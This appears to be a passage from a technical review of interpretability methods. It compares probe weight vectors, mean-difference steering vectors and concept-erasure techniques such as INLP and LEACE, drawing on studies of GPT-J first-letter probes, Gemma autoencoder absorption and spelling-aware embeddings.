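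The steering comparison also favours the mean difference in two ways. Bajwa and Poesio used it to choose the layers, as they acknowledge. They also scaled each shift to cover the gap between the class means as measured along the shift's own direction. The length of a shift is therefore the distance between the means multiplied by the cosine between its direction and the mean difference, as with the edit of length 0.6 along w₁. Some of logistic regression's weakness at steering may come from its shorter shift.

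For two of the behaviours, detection and steering also used different layers. High-stakes awareness was easiest to detect at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. Bajwa and Poesio refitted the directions at those layers, so the results don't compare how well a single vector works for detection and for steering.

A large steering effect doesn't guarantee a change in what the model writes. Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, rated 24 generated replies per setting from 1 to 10. On the real conversations, the mean difference had a steering effect of 1.34 but raised the rating for high-stakes behaviour only from 1.67 to 2.38, while the coherence rating fell from 6.2 to 3.9. For sycophancy, half that shift raised the rating from 1.04 to 9.42, even though the steering effect was −0.92. Bajwa and Poesio didn't check these ratings against human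 judgements.

### Why one vector does not steer every input

A steering vector can shift a model towards a behaviour on average, yet shift it away from that behaviour on many inputs. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger delayed one. Each steering vector was the mean difference between the model's activations on 250 questions with the answer that matched the behaviour filled in and its activations on the same questions with the opposite answer. Braun added the vector at layer 13 and measured how much the model's score for the matching answer rose relative to the other answer on 500 new questions.

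The relative score rose on average but fell on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because for most behaviours a vector computed from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500.

Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. The first was the average cosine between the steering vector and each question's activation difference. Suppose two questions have differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their mean is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with each, so adding it would leave out most of the change that either question needs. The second was how far apart the two classes were along the mean difference, relative to their spread. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how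 the model represents the behaviour.

The thesis also appears to contain cases where a probe can detect a behaviour that the mean difference can't steer. The classes hardly overlapped along the discriminant and logistic directions, even for behaviours that were difficult to steer. But Braun fitted these directions to the same 1,000 activations that the plots show, and 1,000 is too few to rule out overfitting in 4,096 dimensions.

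Successful steering doesn't identify a unique stored direction either. Braun derived steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds of prompt had average cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar and no kind of prompt was consistently best.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a sharper contrast between individual and shared directions. For each question, they averaged the activations that led to a correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that did not. They then rotated the model's last activation before its answer into the resulting direction. Accuracy on LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning. When they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, although a single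 probe per task could detect the helpful activations.

This is weaker evidence against a shared direction than it seems. Fully rotating an activation to a shared target replaces its direction, which also removes what it encoded about the particular question. Adding a shared vector would have been a gentler test. Comparing the 85% with written reasoning is also unfair, because Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to select the activations, and the resulting direction may partly encode the answer itself.

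### Which vector to use

For classification, a low cosine similarity between the trained weight vector and the difference between the class means is no reason to replace a probe that works well on held-out data.

The mean difference is better for describing how embeddings with and without a property differ. The activation pattern is a good substitute when the labels are unavailable, or when the probe predicts a quantity instead of two classes. Both can include correlated features, so a researcher who wants the direction of one feature should match the classes on the others, for instance by comparing tokens of the same grammatical category.

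For steering, the mean difference is a sensible first choice, but the sycophancy results are a reason to test it against a logistic direction with attention pooling. A fair comparison would use both shifts of equal length and shifts scaled to the class gap, and would count the inputs that move the wrong way.

The 26 first-letter directions in the GPT-J study are probe weight vectors, so they are primarily directions for reading the feature. Multiplying each one by the covariance matrix of the token embeddings would give its activation pattern and take little computation. If the cosine between a probe's weight vector and its activation pattern is close to 0.3, as in the LLaMA probes, editing an embedding along the weight vector could change the probe's score without adding much of what distinguishes tokens that begin with that letter.

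## Moving embeddings along or across the probe direction

Watkins and Bloom edited GPT-J's token embeddings along the weight vectors of first-letter probes and checked whether the model then named a different first letter. Edits like these can show whether a direction affects a model's answers, which a probe's accuracy can't. To interpret the results, we need to know how far each edit moves an embedding and which side of the decision boundary the embedding ends up on.

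### Six edits to one embedding

Every embedding is the sum of a part parallel to w and a part in the orthogonal complement. The parallel part is

x∥ = (w · x / |w|²) w.

With x = (4, 2), w = (3, 4) and b = −10, w · x is 20 and |w|² is 25. The parallel part is therefore 0.8 × (3, 4) = (2.4, 3.2), which leaves x⊥ = (1.6, −1.2). The edits below change only the parallel part:

| Edit | Calculation | Result | Score |
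|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (4, 2) | 10 |
| Projection onto the orthogonal complement | x − x∥ | (1.6, −1.2) | −10 |
| Projection onto the decision boundary | x − 0.4w | (2.8, 0.4) | 0 |
| Reflection across the orthogonal complement | x − 2x∥ | (−0.8, −4.4) | −30 |
| Subtraction of k times the parallel part, k = 5 | x − 5x∥ | (−8, −14) | −90 |
| Addition of a multiple of w | x + 0.2w | (4.6, 2.8) | 15 |
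| Replacement of the parallel part by its mean | x⊥ + 0.44w | (2.92, 0.56) | 1 |

The 0.4 in the third row is the score divided by |w|². The last row uses an assumed embedding mean of μ = (1, 2), whose parallel part is (11/25)w = 0.44w.

Subtracting k times the parallel part from the embedding gives a score of (1 − k)(w · x) + b. Projection uses k = 1 and reflection uses k = 2. The score is zero at k = 1 + b/(w · x), which is 0.5 here, so removing half of the parallel part moves the embedding to the boundary.

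Projecting embeddings onto the orthogonal complement of the probe direction gives them all the score b. If b is negative, this edit isn't neutral, because every projected embedding is then classified as a no. In the example, the probability of yes falls to about 0.00005. Projecting onto the decision boundary gives a probability of 0.5, which isn't neutral for a rare class either. Only 9% of the tokens in the GPT-J study begin with S, so a probability of 0.5 would imply considerable evidence that a token begins with S.

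Replacing the parallel part with its mean is usually a better way to remove information than projecting it out, because it puts every embedding at the average position along w. Every embedding then has the same score as the centroid, b + w · μ. In GPT-J, even if w were at 89 degrees to the centroid, the average position along w would be 0.03. If the embeddings varied equally in all directions, 0.03 would be about two standard deviations from zero, so projection, which moves every embedding to zero along w, would put most tokens in an unusual position.

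### Removing a first letter

Watkins and Bloom took more than 1,000 random tokens and projected each token's embedding onto the orthogonal complement of the probe for its first letter. With " peace", for example, they removed the component along the P probe. They then put each edited embedding into the prompt where GPT-J gives a token's first letter after two completed examples.

After projection, GPT-J still gave the right letter for about 94.5% of the tokens, slightly below its 96.7% accuracy on unedited embeddings. In half of the errors, it named the token's second letter.

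Reflection had a larger effect. GPT-J was wrong for 265 of 1,052 tokens, or 25.2%, and 91% of the wrong answers were other letters in the token. Watkins and Bloom also applied the edits to all 46,893 tokens and predicted the first letter by cosine similarity:

| Edit | Right by highest cosine | Right by GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Projection (k = 1) | 74.4% | 94.5% |
| Reflection (k = 2) | 2.5% | 74.8% |

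The cosine method's 74.4% after projection is largely an artefact of the edit. Projection makes the cosine with the correct letter's probe exactly zero, which is still the highest for most tokens because the other 25 cosines are slightly negative. Watkins and Bloom used the correct letter to choose which direction to remove, so the method can often recover that letter from the edited embedding. Projecting out all 26 directions would have made every cosine zero, and the method could not have picked a letter.

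At k = 5, the cosine method classified 0.5% of tokens correctly, compared with the 4% expected from guessing. Among tokens it had originally classified correctly, the prediction changed at an average k of 1.137.

GPT-J usually needed a larger k. Watkins and Bloom tried values up to 29 and found that about 5 generally worked best for stopping the model from answering with the token's first letter. The answer for " hatred" changed from H to A at k = 2, " administration" changed from A to D at 11, and " car" changed from C to R at 17. The answer for " contact" was still C at 29. When the model first changed its answer, the new letter was the token's second letter in 41.7% of cases, its third in 24.3%, its fourth in 10.7%, and a letter from outside the token in only 13.7%.

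These values of k roughly indicate how much GPT-J relies on the probe direction. Suppose the evidence for the correct letter over the runner-up is a sum, and a share s of it comes from the parallel part. Subtracting k times this part leaves 1 − ks of the evidence, so the answer changes at k = 1/s. If the answer changes at k = 5, the share is 20%, and if it still hasn't changed at k = 29, the share is less than 3.5%. A network with 28 nonlinear layers won't follow this rule exactly, but for many tokens most of the evidence seems to come from outside the parallel part.

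Watkins and Bloom instead argue from the projection result that GPT-J can't be using the probes' classifiers, because all 26 biases are negative and every projected embedding would then be classified as not beginning with its letter. This rules out a model that tests each letter's score separately against zero, but not one that compares the 26 scores. Such a model could still pick the right letter with a score of −2.3 if all the others were lower.

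### Adding a new first letter

Watkins and Bloom also tried to make GPT-J name the wrong first letter for a token. They took 100 random tokens, chose three wrong letters for each, and added 0.005 times the weight vector of the chosen letter's probe to the token's embedding. GPT-J named the chosen letter in about 94% of the 300 trials. For instance, adding the M vector to the embedding of " body" made the model answer M but did not change its definition of the word.

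In all 18 failures, GPT-J output the original letter. Sixteen involved Q, X, Y or Z, which have the shortest weight vectors. The X vector has length 86.95, so the edit using it moved embeddings only 0.43 units, compared with 0.61 for a vector of length 121.05. After Watkins and Bloom rescaled all the vectors to a length of 121.05, the success rate rose to 98%.

They also tried half and twice this distance. The table adds the distance from the centroid that Pythagoras's theorem predicts for an ordinary token, assuming that the edit is at right angles to the token's offset from the centroid:

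| Length of the added vector | Predicted distance from the centroid | New letter named | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.05 | Almost never | Mostly intact |
| 0.61 | 1.17 | 98% | Some drift |
| 1.21 | 1.57 | About 100% | Widespread damage |

The last prediction agrees with the distances of about 1.5 to 1.7 that Watkins and Bloom measured. No real token is more than 1.31 from the centroid.

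At 0.30, the probe's answer would almost certainly have changed, although GPT-J's did not. Adding 0.0025w raises the probe's score by 0.0025 × 121.05², or about 37, which multiplies its odds of yes by more than 10¹⁵. GPT-J's answer therefore changes at a very different point from the probe's, even when the embedding moves along the probe direction.

### Whether GPT-J uses the probe directions

Watkins and Bloom conclude that cosine similarity with the probe vectors is a major factor in how GPT-J predicts first letters, although other mechanisms must be involved. Their best evidence is the addition experiment, in which the model named a letter chosen in advance in 98% of trials. General damage to an embedding could make the model lose the right letter, but it wouldn't produce the chosen letter so reliably. The 26 directions also act as controls for one another, since vectors of equal length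 produced different letters.

This shows that the directions can affect the answer, but it does not show that GPT-J normally uses them to identify the letter. Suppose the model instead uses the embedding's component along a vector r, which has a cosine of 0.2 with w. Adding a vector of length 0.61 along w then changes the component along r by about 0.12. A large enough edit along w would therefore change the answer even though w is far from the direction the model uses.

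The edits were large compared with the differences between real tokens. If a token embedding of length 2 has a cosine of 0.05 with the probe for its first letter, its component along the probe direction is 0.1 long. The addition that usually worked was six times this length, and subtraction with k = 5 moves the embedding by 0.5.

One plausible explanation for the weak effect of projection is that the embeddings also encode the first letter in other directions. For example, if the GPT-J weight vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the differences between class means, as the LLaMA probes described earlier did, projection would leave √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 95% of the length of those differences.

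The other possibility is that GPT-J recognises the token and retrieves its spelling in later layers. The embeddings of two random tokens are about 1.4 units apart, so an embedding that has moved 0.1 units is still much closer to its original position than to almost any other token's embedding. In the newer models that Acharya and colleagues studied, later layers added nearly half of the first-letter signal. Removing a direction from the embedding might not prevent this retrieval, even if no other direction encoded the letter.

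To check whether their edits had broken the embeddings, Watkins and Bloom asked GPT-J to define 189 whole-word tokens for which the edit had changed the model's answer to the second letter. In almost every case, the definition survived well after the first letter had changed. At k = 2, GPT-J no longer gave H as the first letter of " hatred", but at k = 10 it still defined the word as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". By k = 20 the definition was circular, and by k = 40 it described a person who doesn't belong to a group.

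This makes general damage a less likely explanation for the lost letters. But knowledge of spelling could be more fragile than knowledge of meaning, so that a move of the same length in any direction would disrupt spelling before meaning. Testing this would require pushing embeddings equally far in random directions and asking for the first letter. Watkins and Bloom report random pushes only for definitions, which deteriorated in the same way.

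A push of 0.5 units in a random direction would be a good control because it would typically move an embedding only about 0.5/64 = 0.008 units along w. If GPT-J failed to identify the first letter as often after this push as it did with k = 5, the removal results would be weak evidence about the probe direction. A second control would subtract an equally long vector along the probe direction for a letter that isn't in the token.

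Watkins and Bloom suggest that distance from the centroid determines when definitions break down, but *Mapping the semantic void* contains evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When GPT-J defined random points about 1 unit from the centroid, its definitions were still mostly about members of groups. These points are as far from the centroid as ordinary tokens are, but they are far from any particular token. The distance an edit has moved an embedding from its own token may therefore be a better warning sign than its distance from the centroid.

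### Removing all linear information

Removing a probe's direction doesn't prevent a new probe from finding the property. In the two-class example from the discussion of estimators, the best weight vector was (1, −0.8), which classified 80% of the points correctly. Projecting it out leaves only the points' positions along (0.8, 1). The class means still differ along that line, and a new probe classifies 59% of the points correctly.

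*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects the embeddings onto the orthogonal complement of its weights, and repeats the process on the result. It stops when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Each new weight vector is orthogonal to the earlier ones, and for two classes n rounds remove at most n dimensions.

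"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, using the 7,500 words farthest each way along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as "mother" minus "father", left accuracy at 80.7%. Although the labels came from a single direction, the words' positions along many other directions were correlated with those labels.

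INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use. A small nonlinear network still recovered the gender labels with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

INLP also often removes more dimensions than necessary, because it removes weight vectors instead of the difference between the class means. In the two-class example, projecting out the mean difference (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes, so one projection is enough. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection of this kind hid gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

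*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a concept is linearly erased if and only if its classes have the same mean embedding. If two classes have the same mean embedding, any linear probe has the same average score on both. For a convex loss such as logistic loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, so a probe that ignores the embedding and always outputs this average score does at least as well.

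The converse follows from the earlier formula for logistic regression. If a probe ignores the embedding, its loss falls fastest when its weights move along the difference between the class means, so a linear probe can do better whenever the class means differ.

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least on average, as measured by squared distance. Its general formula is

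r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that are correlated with the labels after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For two classes the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · Δ)] Δ,

where Δ is the mean difference and w is the weight vector from linear discriminant analysis. LEACE thus measures the property with the weight vector but removes it along the mean difference, as the distinction between reading and representation vectors would suggest.

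In the two-class example, Δ is (1, 0) and μ is the origin. The length of w cancels, so we can use w = (1, −0.8). The point (−0.3, −1) has w · x = 0.5, so LEACE moves it to (−0.3, −1) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (−0.8, −1). It moves both class means to the origin. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for projecting out the mean difference, because LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second.

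LEACE is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The constant comes from subtracting μ inside the formula. It isn't needed to make the class means equal, but it keeps the overall mean at μ. Without it, the edit would also shift every embedding by the same vector, which matters for GPT-J because its centroid is far from the origin.

Replacing the parallel part with its mean works the same way. If the embeddings vary equally in every direction, LEACE is exactly this replacement along the mean difference. If their mean is also zero, LEACE reduces to ordinary projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering methods that delete a concept are a special case of LEACE under these two conditions.

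Belrose and colleagues also included a random control, which the GPT-J study lacks. They erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions left the loss at 0.69. An earlier erasure method, which has no constant term and ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24, so much of its effect probably came from damage to other information.

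*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC when both classes have the same mean score. Suppose all negatives score 0, three quarters of the positives score 1, and the remaining positives score −3. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a random positive outranks a random negative 75% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 also classifies 75% of the positives and all of the negatives correctly.

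LEACE would allow a better removal test on GPT-J. With the 26 first letters as classes, it would remove at most 25 of the 4,096 dimensions and apply the same map to every token, so the edit couldn't reveal the right answer. If GPT-J still named most first letters correctly, it would have to be using nonlinear information, such as the identity of the token. If its accuracy fell sharply, and erasing 25 random dimensions had little effect, that would be good evidence that it relies on linearly encoded letters.

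### First-letter directions in later models

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith, Bloom and colleagues (2024) studied first letters again, using a newer model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained logistic probes on activations instead of token embeddings and evaluated them only on a held-out 20% of tokens. They then compared the probes with the individual units, or latents, of sparse autoencoders.

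No autoencoder matched the probes' F1 scores. One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't activate on " short". A latent specific to the word "short" activated instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent has taken over part of the general feature. Autoencoders are trained to use few latents at a time, and representing both "short" and "begins with S" in one latent uses one instead of two.

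The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added about the same amount along the probe direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for S over the other letters fell sharply. After they removed the part of the latent along the probe direction, switching off what remained had no significant effect.

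This is more convincing than the GPT-J removal experiment because it includes a comparison with a larger edit. The latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction, so its perpendicular part is about eight times as long as the part along the probe direction, yet only the shorter part affected the letter. The model also produces this displacement itself when it reads " short". However, the test covers only one latent and one word, so it doesn't show that Gemma reads every first letter this way.

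The autoencoders also suggest that a first-letter probe can combine several features. In one, two latents aligned with the L probe, one for lowercase "l" and the other for uppercase "L". The first-letter task is still a benchmark for autoencoders, and *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it to measure absorption.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) deliberately adds spelling information to token embeddings. It uses a learned vector for each possible byte, which for English text means each character. The method takes the vectors for a token's first 16 bytes, rotates each according to its byte's position in the token, adds them up, rescales the sum, and averages it with the ordinary token embedding.

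They trained models of about 40 to 800 million parameters with and without this change. In the largest model, accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version could spell words backwards. The test loss fell from 2.912 to 2.897, and across model sizes the improvement matched what about 8% more computation would give. A variant that used only the first character lowered the loss to 2.907, a third as much.

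The gain suggests that ordinary embeddings lack some spelling information that a model can use, or that learning it from text is inefficient. In a smaller model, training on ten times as much data only reduced the difference in loss from 0.025 to 0.021.

These embeddings would also make a good test case for probes, because a spelling bee model has a vector for S in first position by design, while nobody knows which vector, if any, represents an initial S in GPT-J. The spelling bee model's ordinary token embeddings may also learn something about spelling, however. A researcher could compare the designed vector with a probe's weight vector and with the mean difference, then subtract each of the three to see which removes the letter most cleanly.
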